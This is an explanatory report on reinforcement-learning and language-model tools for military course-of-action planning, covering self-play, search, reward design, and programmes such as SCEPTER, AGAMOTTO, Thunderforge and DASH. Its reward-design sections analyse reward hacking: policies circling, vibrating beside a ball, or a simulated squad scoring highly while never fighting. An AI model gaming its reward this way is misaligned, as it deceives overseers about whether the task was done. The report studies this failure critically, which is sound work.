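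Imitation requires records of good human play, which armed forces often lack. Möbius and colleagues had none, so they generated examples with scripts. These examples sped up early learning but kept the policy close to the scripts' behavior, and the team switched to a curriculum. Imitation also isn't always necessary. An earlier program for Generals.io learned from expert games and reached the top 25 on the public ranking, while the 2026 program learned without expert games and reached first place. But the later team had a far faster simulator, and a planner that depends on a slow military simulator may still need to begin with imitation.

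### Practising against itself

A policy needs an enemy to train against. The easiest to build is a script, but a script repeats the same mistakes, and a policy can earn a high score just by learning to exploit them. In self-play, the opponents are copies or earlier versions of the policy, so the enemy improves as the policy does.

Self-play can cycle through the same strategies. The attacker learns to go north, the defender learns to guard the north, the attacker switches to the south, and eventually both are back where they started. AlphaStar, the program that DeepMind trained to play StarCraft II in 2019, avoided this with a league of opponents. Some existed only to find weaknesses in the main players, which reduces the main players' exploitability, or how much an opponent can gain by adapting to them. OpenAI Five, which reached superhuman play in the video game Dota 2, practised against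 a mixture of its current and past versions and used detailed, hand-designed rewards.

Newer results suggest that some of this machinery is unnecessary. Straka and colleagues trained their Generals.io policy only against its current self, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the game, both sides move simultaneously, and each can see no further than the cells next to its own territory. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the policy beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months of public play. The two humans still won 26 and 36 per cent of their games, so a player following its advice could still have lost.

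DeepMind's DeepNash reached third place among human Stratego players on the Gravon games site in 2022, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In 2025, the program Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has the best title record in the game's history, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Sokota and colleagues spread the match over three weeks, paid him extra for every win or draw, and told him the program would not adapt to him. He had time to look for a weakness but found none he could use repeatedly. Training Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars.

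### Searching before each decision

Ataraxos adjusts its policy before each move. A *belief network* produces likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, much as the fusion software in the previous section might keep sample situations. The program plays out several moves in each arrangement, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and, for that turn only, shifts its policy towards the moves that did best.

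Search can greatly improve small policies. In *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Palma, Santos and Dias (2025) trained a policy by self-play on a simplified board war game. Against a scripted opponent on randomly generated maps, it won about 60 per cent of its games without search. With search, it won 93 per cent as the first player and 80 per cent as the second.

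A planner that searches needs a fast simulator during the operation as well as during training. Board games are easy to simulate because their rules are exact and a computer can apply them millions of times a second. Sokota and colleagues claim only that their method suits problems for which somebody can build a fast, accurate simulator. Their result weakens the argument that hidden information by itself puts war beyond reinforcement learning, but the quality of the simulator remains the larger obstacle.

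### What the military experiments found

The experiments closest to military planning are much more modest. In most of them, the opponent followed a script or a fixed plan.

| Experiment | Size | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned managers over scripted units (Atlatl) | 10 × 10 hexagons, 6 or 9 units a side | Scripted | Mean score 490, against −1 for scripts alone and −603 for a policy ordering each unit |
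| Red Force Response, air strike | 200 × 100 km, about 12 Red aircraft plus supporting units | Did not learn | Won 91%, against 27% for a plan set by a user |
| Red Force Response, coastal defence | 1 frigate, 6 jets and 4 howitzers against 1 frigate and 11 tank groups | Fixed plan | Won 85% |
| Tiger Claw in StarCraft II | One task force | Scripted | Slightly higher score than a human player, with fewer losses |
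| Tiger Claw in OpSim | One task force | Not clearly stated | Average Blue losses of about 0.5 units, against 4 under expert rules |
| ReLeGSim | Battalion attack | Not clearly stated | No win rates published |
| Board war game | 5 × 5 hexagons, 3 units a side | Scripted | Won 80–93% with search |

The Atlatl result is the best evidence for hierarchy. Black and Darken trained the managers and the unit-level policy for the same 10 million steps, and the managers did far better in all five versions of the experiment. But both were still improving when training ended, so the unit-level policy might have caught up with more time. The gain over scripts alone varied from about 130 points to over 730. The researchers tested each policy against the script it had trained against and with the same random seed, the number that determines which scenarios the simulator generates. The scores are therefore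 weak evidence of how the policies would perform against a new opponent or on an unfamiliar map.

The comparisons with humans are weak evidence. One person played 10 games of Tiger Claw in StarCraft II, while the policy trained on 8,000 battles and was tested on 100. Goecks and colleagues, at the same laboratory, describe the artificial commander as significantly better than the human baseline, but these first-year figures support only a rough tie. In Red Force Response, the 27 per cent figure comes from a plan that a user wrote in advance and that could not change once the battle began.

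A fixed opponent is less of a problem in Red Force Response than elsewhere, because the tool is meant to show a Blue commander how an enemy could defeat a particular Blue plan. In the air scenario, the learned Red force developed two sensible tactics that nobody had written into its policy. It held its aircraft at the edge of Blue's missile range until all of them could attack the air defences together, and it sent fighters to protect a ground station, because Red won more often when it kept receiving satellite data. Chance and colleagues add that a real Red commander might refuse the risks the learned force took, but that Blue should still prepare for them.

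The policy in ReLeGSim made similar progress. Halfway through training it mostly attacked head-on, and by the end it went round to the north or south.

None of this work shows that a policy can handle a larger operation than it trained on. When Palma and colleagues moved a simpler version of their game from a 5 × 5 board to boards of up to 12 × 12, the win rate fell sharply, and giving the network more computing steps did not help. *IFPV* (2026) argues that automated planners struggle to produce plans that real units could carry out with the supplies they have. Better results may exist in secret, as Park and colleagues note that security rules and commercial restrictions keep most evaluations of complete planning systems from the public.

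### DARPA's SCEPTER programme

DARPA's SCEPTER program is the most ambitious public attempt to go beyond small scenarios. *SCEPTER* states that the program aims for machine-generated strategies that can compete with human ones in planning real warfare, as judged in simulators the military already trusts.

The SCEPTER programme is modelled on chess engines, which players use to analyse their games and find better moves. Breaking Defense's *3 ways DARPA aims to tame ‘strategic chaos’ with AI* quotes Aaron Kofford, the programme's manager and a chess player, as calling it "a tool for humans". He acknowledges that the comparison has limits, because a chess engine chooses from a short list of legal moves, while a force leaving its base has no such list. SCEPTER therefore uses human expertise to narrow the options before the software searches them.

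DARPA hired three contractors to do this in different ways. Charles River Analytics combines experts' rules of thumb with machine learning. Parallax Advanced Research has military experts draw flowcharts of what could plausibly follow each event. A retired Air Force sergeant drew one with almost a thousand events. BAE Systems builds what it calls tailorable abstractions, which are simplified copies of military simulators. It runs the full simulator, trains a smaller model on the output, and runs the smaller model over and over. Experts decide which details the smaller model can leave out.

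DARPA says such methods can explore scenarios with up to 10,000 agents at 10,000 to 100,000 times real time. At the lower speed, a day of fighting takes less than nine seconds. The best few courses of action then go back to the detailed simulators and to human reviewers. This check should catch plans that work only because the copy omitted something important. It cannot recover a good plan that the copy scored badly, because that plan is not sent back for review.

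DARPA has published speeds but no results from the comparison with human planners. In 2023 Kofford told Breaking Defense that the work was still at the "can this possibly work?" stage. *AI-Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro-symbolic Methods* (2024), by Harradon, Golan and colleagues at Charles River, gives some idea of what followed, although its abstract does not name SCEPTER. They extended StarCraft II with sea, undersea and support functions and gave the policy a small set of meaningful actions to choose from. Their simplified model ran about 10,000 times faster than real time, which shows how quickly the software can generate plans but not whether the plans are good.

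### Chinese "virtual commander" research

The South China Morning Post reports that researchers at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University in Shijiazhuang have built a "virtual commander" and given it supreme command in large computer war games involving every branch of the armed forces. The developers keep the program inside a laboratory. The newspaper says the program imitates a human commander's experience, ways of thinking, personality and even flaws.

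The report relies on a paper by the developers, led by the engineer Jia Chenxing, in the Chinese-language journal *Common Control & Simulation*. The institution, lead researcher and journal are specific enough for others to check. No independent test of how well the program plans is public. The program may not be a reinforcement-learning planner in the usual sense, because copying a commander's personality and flaws sounds more like imitation than learning to maximise a score.

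China also has a war-gaming system called War Skull. Its second generation, which dates from 2020, can switch between strategies for different opponents. Defense One (2025), drawing on a Taiwanese defence institute, calls War Skull's value in real combat uncertain.

Chinese military writing does not present such systems as replacements for commanders. War on the Rocks found that the number of articles on AI and command in the armed forces' official newspaper that explicitly reserve the final decision for a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, somewhat faster than the paper's coverage of AI as a whole. The count is evidence of what the military allows its writers to say, which may differ from what its laboratories are building.

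## Defining success for the system

Training pushes a policy towards whatever scores highest, so the reward has to express the commander's aims in numbers, though commanders usually state them in words. An order might tell a battalion to seize a bridge by dawn, keep enough strength to hold it for two days, and spare the town. A human subordinate can fill gaps in such an order, because any officer knows that a bridge is little use to a force too weak to defend it. Training relies on the reward alone, so if the reward measures only whether the bridge is taken, a policy that takes it with the last surviving company scores as well as one that takes it with the battalion intact.

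Engineers call a reward misspecified when it doesn't match the real aim. This is common even where people largely agree on the aim. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines nine published reward functions for self-driving cars. Seven of them give a higher score to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that never leaves its parking space.

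### Paying for results and paying for progress

A terminal reward comes at the end of a run and depends on the result. In the simulated air-combat system in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026), victory adds 1,000 points and defeat subtracts 1,000. This makes the aim clear, but according to the paper, training on the result alone is often inefficient and unstable. New policies had the same difficulty in Generals.io.

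Engineers therefore add small rewards for progress, called shaping rewards. The same system rewards an aircraft for pointing its nose at a nearby enemy and penalizes it when a missile is approaching. *DRG-MAPPO* (2026) uses similar rewards and penalties, and adds a reward for each kill and a penalty for each aircraft lost.

A shaping reward gives a policy points for behaviour that its designers expect to lead to winning, but the policy can earn those points without winning. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes two old examples. A soccer robot that earned points for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate. A simulated bicycle that earned points for moving towards a goal learned to ride in small circles. Circling earns points overall whenever the bicycle loses fewer points by riding away from the goal than it gains by riding back.

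A policy can still score well without doing the task it was meant to learn. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to write rewards for a puzzle in which the player must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One reward gave 0.02 points for every step forward. The policy learned to score well by walking in circles, and solved the puzzle only about 5 per cent of the time.

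Translating a commander's orders into rewards can encourage the wrong behavior. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) trains a policy to carry out commands in a strategy game. By default, the policy gains 12 points for success and loses 8 for running out of time or 6 for outright failure. Under these rewards alone, a policy that cannot succeed scores higher by failing at once than by trying until time runs out. The paper also adds smaller rewards for progress, and it does not assume that they leave the best policy unchanged.

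There is a form of shaping that does. The simplest version charges as much for retreat as it pays for approach, so that circling earns nothing. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) pays a drone this way for closing the distance to its destination. The general version gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays for the change:

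F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before a decision, s′ is the situation after it, and γ is the discount factor from the training cycle. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to a bridge in kilometres, and ignore discounting for a moment. Moving from 5 km to 4 km pays 1 point and moving back costs 1 point. With discounting, the payments over a run of N decisions add up to

γᴺΦ(end) − Φ(start)

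because everything in between cancels. If engineers set the potential to zero whenever a run ends, every policy that starts from the same place collects the same total. The shaping then cannot change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known shaping failures to payments that did not have this form. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other kind of added payment can make a worse policy look best, unless the engineers know more about the task.

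The guarantee covers which policy is best, not whether training will find it. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) works through a navigation task in which stepping into lava ends the run. Halfway to the goal, the best step forward earns at most 0.12 points of shaping reward, while stepping into the lava earns 0.5 because the potential jumps from −0.5 to zero when the run ends. The shaping totals are equal over a whole run, but training may find the lava bonus long before it finds the goal. A squad trained with the same formula would get a similar bonus for being wiped out halfway to its objective, offset only by the penalty for losing the squad.

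### AGAMOTTO's squad that would not fight

AGAMOTTO, the Army Cyber Institute's prototype, is a planning tool for leaders of small units, who have no staff to help them. *AGAMOTTO* describes a test in which a squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad of the same size. The fight took place in a digital copy of Razish, a mock village at an Army training centre in California. Both sides had only small arms, and the policy received only the positions of the squad and its objective.

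Training ran on a desktop computer costing $4,000 to $5,000, to represent a machine a small unit could have on site. Training had to finish within six hours, roughly the time squad and platoon leaders get to plan. The simulator ran at 50 times normal speed, and each run lasted at most 5,000 steps.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Enemy squad destroyed (ends the run) | +5 |
| Friendly squad destroyed (ends the run) | −5 |
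| One enemy soldier killed | +0.45 |
| One friendly soldier killed | −0.50 |
| Decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
| Decision that takes it farther away | −0.0008 |
| Collision with an obstacle | −0.002 |
| Time runs out | 0 |

Everything in this list looks reasonable. It rewards destroying the enemy, penalizes losses, and guides the squad in the right direction. The baseline version also had a small curiosity bonus, as Red Force Response did. Four other versions each changed one thing.

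| Version | Average reward | Enemy kills per run | Friendly losses per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
| No curiosity bonus | 8.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Smaller learning steps | 1.77 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Shorter horizon | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
| No squad kill and loss rewards | 2.04 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

All five versions finished within four hours, and none fought well enough to count as a success. The version with the shorter horizon had the highest score but never killed an enemy soldier. The only version with any kills had the second-lowest score, partly because it had fewer ways to earn points. Its result is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't make clear exactly which rewards were dropped or whether "kills" means soldiers or whole squads.

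The paper attributes this to training that converged too early on a local optimum. A local optimum is a policy that scores better than any slight variation of it but worse than some very different policy, such as the plan a squad leader might have drawn up by hand.

The reward table suggests a further explanation, which the paper does not discuss. Killing all ten enemy soldiers without loss earns 10 × 0.45 + 5 = 9.5 points and ends the run. Getting closer to the enemy at every one of 5,000 steps would earn 5,000 × 0.002 = 10 points without a fight. The baseline's 7.75 points probably came from approaching, because the table lists no other positive reward for a squad that kills nobody. The table gives this reward per decision, apparently regardless of the distance covered, so a squad could keep earning it for longer by taking small steps. Even pacing back and forth for a whole run would earn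 3 points, because a step away loses less than half of what a step closer earns.

That comparison uses undiscounted totals, whereas the training discounted later rewards with γ at 0.99. At that rate, an endless stream of approach rewards is worth only 0.2 points when the squad decides whether to attack, so a squad certain to win should attack. But losing all ten soldiers deducts 10 points, so an attack is worthwhile only if the squad wins more than about 52 per cent of the time, even before counting the winner's casualties. A squad that has barely learned to fight an equal enemy could easily fall short of that. The reward table may therefore have favoured not fighting, at least early on, and so partly caused the local optimum, because a squad that avoids fights gets no practice at winning them.

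Wang and colleagues treat a high score with a low success rate as a warning sign, and AGAMOTTO's baseline shows this pattern. The warning is only a reason to look more closely. In a small test on one of their puzzles, switching it off raised the success rate from 71 to 100 per cent, apparently because false alarms had led the language model to rewrite rewards that were working.

AGAMOTTO proposes, but has not yet tested, starting from the leader's own plan, and considers two methods. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) rewards the policy for resembling the plan and ignores the mission rewards. AWAC (advantage-weighted actor-critic) learns from the plan and then tries to improve on it using the mission rewards. If the reward table is part of the problem, AWAC might bring the squad to the enemy and then train it to hang back again. A simpler first experiment would be to rerun the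 baseline with the rewards for approaching the enemy in potential-based form.

### What a casualty costs

Fixing the shaping leaves a harder problem, because the outcomes themselves need weights. Suppose plan A succeeds with probability 0.80 and costs 300 expected casualties, while plan B succeeds with probability 0.65 and costs 100. Success is worth 1,000 points, and each casualty costs w points. The scores are

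A = 800 − 300w

B = 650 − 100w

They are equal when 200w = 150, so w = 0.75.

| Points per casualty | Plan A | Plan B | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 650 | 600 | A |
| 0.75 | 575 | 575 | Tie |
| 1.00 | 500 | 550 | B |
| 7.00 | −1,300 | −50 | Neither, if waiting costs nothing |

As with the trucks in the convoy example, changing only the penalty reverses the advice. The tipping point also depends on the simulator's estimates. If plan A's real chance of success is 0.75, the ranking reverses at 0.50 points instead.

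In practice, the person trying to get the training to work may choose w. Knox and colleagues asked the teams behind the self-driving research how they had designed their rewards. All eight teams that answered had adjusted the weights by trial and error until the policy behaved satisfactorily. An engineer who lowers a casualty weight because the simulated battalion will not attack is unintentionally making a command decision.

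The commander who is accountable for the operation is a better choice, within limits set by higher headquarters and the government. The right weight differs between operations, since 200 extra casualties might be acceptable to save a city but not to gain a hill. Commanders could say how many extra casualties they would accept to raise the chance of success from 65 to 80 per cent, though few could say what a casualty is worth in points. An answer of 200 casualties implies a weight of 0.75, and 100 implies 1.5.

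Knox and colleagues test existing rewards with this kind of question, which finds the point where two options are equally good. For each of nine reward functions, they calculated the crash rate at which driving scores no better than leaving the car parked. In every case, that rate was at least as high as their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. A squad leader might want to see a similar check on AGAMOTTO's table before training begins. Destroying the enemy squad while losing nine of the ten friendly soldiers still earns 5 points, while staying safely out of the fight earns only the points for movement.

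### Civilians, escalation and the peace afterwards

Leaving an outcome out of the reward has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. AGAMOTTO's fight takes place in a village, but its reward table has no entry for civilians. It deducts 0.002 points for bumping into an obstacle and would deduct nothing for killing a villager. That may be acceptable in an early prototype, but not in a tool that plans real attacks.

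Engineers could add a penalty for each civilian harmed, but a large enough military gain can always outweigh it. If success earns 1,000 points and each civilian death subtracts 5, a plan that raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points scores higher even if it is expected to kill 19 more civilians. Engineers could also set a limit on expected harm, so that the system discards any plan expected to exceed it, whatever the military gain. Limits suit rules that a commander has no authority to waive, such as a ban on striking hospitals. Penalties can then rank the remaining plans. Both methods need a simulator that represents where civilians are, and many combat simulators were built for other purposes.

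Escalation is harder to score, because the harm it does depends on how an enemy government reacts, and battle simulators do not normally model governments. The peace afterwards is also hard to score, because a training run usually ends when the battle does, so later events add nothing to the return. A plan that wins a town by destroying its power station scores the same as one that leaves the station working. Designers could give points for the condition of the town at the end of the run, but the number of points would again be a guess about what makes a peace last.

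### The chance of winning and the margin of victory

A reward can define even "victory" in different ways. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, points out that AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go champion in 2016, maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin. It would choose a 90 per cent chance of a narrow win over an 89 per cent chance of a large one. Simpson thinks this probably helped it find surprising moves, since human players tend to treat a big lead as a sign that they are winning. Ignoring the margin does little harm in Go, because a narrow win counts as much as a large one and the next game starts with an empty board.

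An army has to fight its next battle with the forces that survive this one. Suppose one plan wins 90 per cent of the time and leaves 20 tanks out of 100, while another wins 89 per cent of the time and leaves 80. A system rewarded only for winning will choose the first plan. Most commanders would give up one percentage point to keep 60 more tanks, particularly as no simulator can estimate the chance of winning that precisely.

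Rewarding the margin of victory causes the opposite error, because it can favor a gamble over a certain win. For example, one plan might always win by 30 points, while another wins by 100 half the time and loses by 20 otherwise. The second plan has a higher average margin (40 points) but loses half its battles. A commander defending a capital should prefer the certain win. One option is to reward victory and add a smaller reward for the forces left at the end, but then the designers must again decide how much a tank or a soldier is worth.

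### The body count in Vietnam

Armed forces had trouble with misleading measures long before machine learning. In Vietnam, where holding territory meant little, US units reported how many enemy soldiers they had killed, and superiors judged officers partly on the total. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Officers typically commanded in the field for six or twelve months, which was too short to build up local government, so the body count was the one number they could reliably raise.

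The worst example he gives is Operation Speedy Express, in which a US division reported 10,899 enemy dead but recovered only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 bodies. Officials working to win over the population were furious because the operation undid years of their work, but the general in command was later promoted.

In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed 173 US Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam, and 64 per cent replied. According to Jones's *Post-War Truth Telling*, 61 per cent of them said that body counts were often inflated, and 55 per cent called the ratio of enemy to friendly dead a misleading measure of progress. Gallitelli reports that only 2 per cent considered the body count an effective measure of success. One general, quoted in History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*, shuddered to think how many US soldiers had died "on a body-counting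 mission".

Askonas disputes part of this story, arguing that the totals at headquarters were probably within 15 or 20 per cent of the truth. The largest share came from artillery and bombing, where the estimates were more careful than those of small patrols. Headquarters also tracked more than 180 other measures. He thinks US leaders made a larger error in badly underestimating how many losses North Vietnam would accept and how well it could limit them by avoiding battle.

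His account is the more troubling one for reinforcement learning. A policy rewarded for kills would learn to seek them even where they do not bring the war closer to an end. A simulator counts the dead perfectly, which prevents anyone from inflating the figure but does not correct this mistake, and better counting would not have corrected it in Vietnam either.

### The case for writing the weights down

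Human staffs also use crude measures, such as force ratios, rates of advance and casualty estimates. Gallitelli, who is sceptical of numerical planning, cites work on 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991 that found such figures useful for judging how battles turn out. The same work stresses morale, training and surprise, which are much harder to count. A staff that recommends one plan over another has also given casualties some weight, but it may never have stated how much, and two officers who agree on the plan may weigh casualties quite differently.

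When the reward is written down, the staff can at least ask why a friendly soldier counts for 0.50 and an enemy for 0.45, and try other values. If plan A stays ahead at every weight that any of them would defend, they can stop arguing about the weight. If the ranking changes at a weight of 0.75, the commander knows which judgement the decision depends on. Knox and colleagues also recommend keeping the true reward separate from any shaping and reporting both, so that a high score for progress cannot hide a failed mission. Readers can see AGAMOTTO's failure because the paper lists kills and losses beside the score.

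Inspection has limits, since the problem in AGAMOTTO's table becomes clear only after multiplying 0.002 by 5,000. Varying the weights is also harder for a learned policy than for two finished plans. A computer can rescore finished plans at once, but a new casualty weight may call for a plan the policy never learned to make, and finding it requires retraining. AGAMOTTO's baseline took 3.8 hours to train on a desktop computer, so a leader with six hours to plan could try only one set of weights.

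## Giving commanders options: methods, trials and use in war

A policy trained on one set of weights normally recommends one plan, but a commander expects at least three courses of action and wants to know how each could go wrong. The three highest-scoring plans rarely help, because they are often the same plan with one company moved. Engineers therefore have to make the system search for distinct plans and show the results in a form staff can check.

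### From one policy to a menu

The simplest way to get different plans is to vary the reward weights. Retraining for every set of weights is slow, so engineers can instead include the weights in the policy's input. The training program picks new weights for each simulated battle, and the policy learns to fight more cautiously when casualties count for more. The staff can then request one plan with a penalty of 0.50 points per casualty and another with a penalty of 1.00 without retraining. The initial training takes longer, though, and the policy may plan badly at weights that rarely came up in training.

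Staff who only vary the weights can also miss a good compromise. In the casualty example, plan A had an 80 per cent chance of success and 300 expected casualties, and plan B had a 65 per cent chance and 100 expected casualties. A third plan, C, might have a 70 per cent chance and 200 expected casualties. If success is worth 1,000 points and each expected casualty subtracts w points, C scores 700 − 200w. Plan A beats it whenever w is below 1, and plan B beats it whenever w is above 0.5, so C never scores highest. But a commander who can accept at most 200 expected casualties should choose C, because it has the best chance of success within that limit. The system will offer C only if the staff can set limits as well as weights.

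Another method is to penalise similarity. The system picks the best plan first, then scores every other candidate as

J − λS

where J is the candidate's expected reward, S is its similarity to the closest plan already on the menu (from 0 to 1), and λ (lambda) is the number of points the designers will give up for variety. Suppose the best plan attacks in the north and scores 100. A near-copy scores 98 and has a similarity of 0.95, while an attack in the south scores 85 and has a similarity of 0.2. With λ at 10, the near-copy comes second, by 88.5 to 83. With λ at 20, the southern attack comes second, by 81 to 79.

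The designers also have to decide what counts as similar. If the similarity measure S compares only the units' routes, two plans can look very different even though both would fail if the same bridge were destroyed. A commander would learn more from plans that each depend on something different. Engineers can get closer to this by sorting plans into a grid, for example by main route and source of supply, and keeping the best plan found in each square.

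DARPA now has a program whose main aim is to produce varied plans. DARPA's *DISCORD* describes a "tactics engine" that would combine live sensor data with detailed simulation and give commanders "a portfolio of diverse strategies" instead of one optimised answer. This is partly meant to make the commander's choice hard for an enemy to predict. An enemy with a copy of a planner that gives one answer could run it and learn the next move. If the planner gave three good answers, the enemy would learn the options but not which one the commander had chosen, provided the commander doesn't always take the top-ranked plan.

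DISCORD carries out Ender's Foundry, one of seven "Pace-Setting Projects" in the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer, describes it in *Written Statement for the Record* as a simulation environment for developing new tactics and improving how people and machines work together, using data from live exercises. DARPA does not mention reinforcement learning in its description of DISCORD. It asks for simplified physics models, game theory, and control methods that keep replanning a short way ahead, according to the solicitation notice reproduced on the contracting site FedOps. A bidder could use reinforcement learning alongside these but does not have to. Proposals were due in July 2026 and the program lasts 24 months, so it cannot finish before the summer of 2028.

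### Testing and ranking the options

A simulator can test every proposed plan against far more enemy responses than a staff can war-game by hand. In the invented example below, the staff estimate a 50 per cent chance that the enemy will hold the river, a 30 per cent chance that it will counterattack, and a 20 per cent chance that it will fall back and lay an ambush.

| Plan | Chance of success if the enemy holds | If the enemy counterattacks | If the enemy lays an ambush | Average | Worst case |
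|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in the north | 90% | 70% | 20% | 70% | 20% |
| Attack in the south | 75% | 65% | 55% | 68% | 55% |
| Infiltrate at night | 60% | 60% | 65% | 61% | 60% |

The northern attack has the best average and the night infiltration has the best worst case. Many commanders would prefer the southern attack, because its average is only two points below the northern attack's and its worst case is much better. A single ranking would hide this trade-off, so the screen should show the whole table.

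The two-point difference may be due to chance. After 100 simulated battles per plan, each average is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. Measuring the difference to within one point would take about 16,000 battles per plan, which a fast simulator can run but a detailed one usually can't. Running more battles also wouldn't correct a mistake in the simulator.

The list of enemy responses matters as much as the number of battles. If the staff leave out the ambush, the northern attack wins easily. To find responses the staff missed, engineers can train an enemy policy against each plan, as the British tool Red Force Response does, and add the policy's best counter to the table.

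Averages also hide the spread of outcomes. One plan might result in 100 casualties in every battle, while another results in 20 in nine battles out of ten and 820 in the tenth. Both average 100. A display that also shows the average for the worst 5 per cent of battles would give 100 for the first plan and 820 for the second.

### Making a plan understandable

Replaying the plan in the simulator is the most familiar form of explanation. An officer watches the units move on a map and stops the replay where something looks wrong. This works well for catching a policy that does the wrong thing. Anyone who watched a replay of AGAMOTTO's top-scoring squad, for example, would have seen that it never killed an enemy soldier. But a replay shows only one battle, which may have been lucky, so the staff should watch a typical run and a bad run of each plan. A replay also doesn't show why the policy chose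 any order, and it omits anything the simulator doesn't model, such as fuel.

A plan can also appear as orders in plain language. In ReLeGSim, for example, the policy's actual output is written orders, which contain instructions but no reasons. Engineers could ask a language model to add the reasons, but a language model that sees only the orders would be guessing. It might give a convincing explanation that the policy went south to avoid artillery, when the policy had learned to go south because the simulated enemy was slow to turn.

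A third method is to train a simpler model to imitate the policy. A decision tree, for example, is a short chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the drone reports the town clear. Officers can read the whole tree and question its rules. Engineers measure how often the tree and the policy agree, but agreement can be high overall and low in one kind of situation. Suppose 60 of 1,000 test situations involve jammed communications, and the tree and the policy disagree in 50 situations, 45 of them with jamming. They then agree in 95% of all situations but in only a quarter of those with jamming. Staff who had learned the policy from the tree would often be wrong about what it recommends in these unusual situations.

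Commanders also benefit from seeing what would change the recommendation. In the reserve example, the screen could display "move the reserve, unless you think the chance that the brigade is at the crossing is below 67 per cent", so the commander knows which fact to check. This method works fairly well for one changed input at a time, but it gives little information about the effect of several changing together, which is common when the whole intelligence picture is wrong.

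DARPA wants DISCORD's results to be explainable enough for operators and commanders to validate, according to the FedOps notice. A replay would help them check what a plan does in the simulator, but checking the reasons for the plan is harder.

### Language-model advisers that draft plans

A language-model adviser produces fluent explanations by default, which makes it attractive to staffs. In an early example, the Army Research Laboratory's COA-GPT, developers gave a general-purpose model a description of the mission and ran the resulting plans in a military version of StarCraft II.

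Thunderforge is the more current and much larger effort. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology firms, announced it in March 2025 with Scale AI as the lead contractor. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that it combines Lattice, a data-sharing system from the defence company Anduril, with language models from Microsoft and Scale AI. The unit's statement, quoted in Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* (2025), also lists simulations and "interactive agent-based wargaming", in which many software actors each make their own moves. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether any of these actors learned to play through reinforcement learning. According to Defense One, in May 2025 Indo-Pacific Command was about to use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an exercise that helps certify its subordinate headquarters for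 combat.

A language model differs most clearly from a reinforcement-learning planner when the orders change. If a commander adds "do not damage the power station", a language model can read the sentence and draft a plan around it. A reinforcement-learning planner can take account of the power station only if its designers put one in the simulator and the reward. But the language model has not learned from practice battles that the southern road is too slow. It predicts what a good plan would look like from the text it was trained on. In experiments with theatre-army staff officers at the Army War College, which educates senior officers, language models were unreliable at calculation, reasoning about geography and remembering long exchanges, according to Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*.

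The two methods can partly offset each other's weaknesses. A language model could turn the commander's order into a few candidate plans, and a simulator or an opponent trained by machine learning could then test them. The staff would still have to check that the plans matched the order, because the tests would not show whether the language model had misread it.

The only public performance figure for Thunderforge comes from its vendor. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page on Defense One's website, advertises an e-book with results from the project's work at the Pacific and European commands. The headline is ambiguous because working 36 per cent faster would shorten a ten-day job to about 7.4 days, while the 36 per cent cut in planning time advertised in the text underneath would shorten it to 6.4 days. The page contains no method for measuring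 the time saved and no claim about whether the plans were better.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published more numbers than anyone else comparing machine-made options with human ones. They come from DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series that began in Las Vegas in 2025. Software teams have a week or two to build a tool for one part of battle management, the job of directing aircraft and weapons during an operation. Military crews then use the tools on simulated problems. The Air Force says little about how the tools work. Its officers' remarks suggest that some contain language models, but none has been publicly identified as a reinforcement-learning planner.

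After the first sprint, the Air Force said software made planning seven times faster. Colonel Christopher Cannon told Breaking Defense that machine errors were "on par with human error, not bad for a week's worth of coding".

The second sprint, in July 2025, dealt with choosing the best available weapon for a known target. Six companies and one military team watched crews work without help and then built their tools. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the tools responded in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

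Officials' estimates of how much faster the machines were than people in this sprint differ by a factor of 25. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said that the machines took about eight seconds to produce ten courses of action, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. The machines were therefore 120 times faster at producing a set of options, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that they were 400 times faster per option. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes a figure of only 16 times from Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments.

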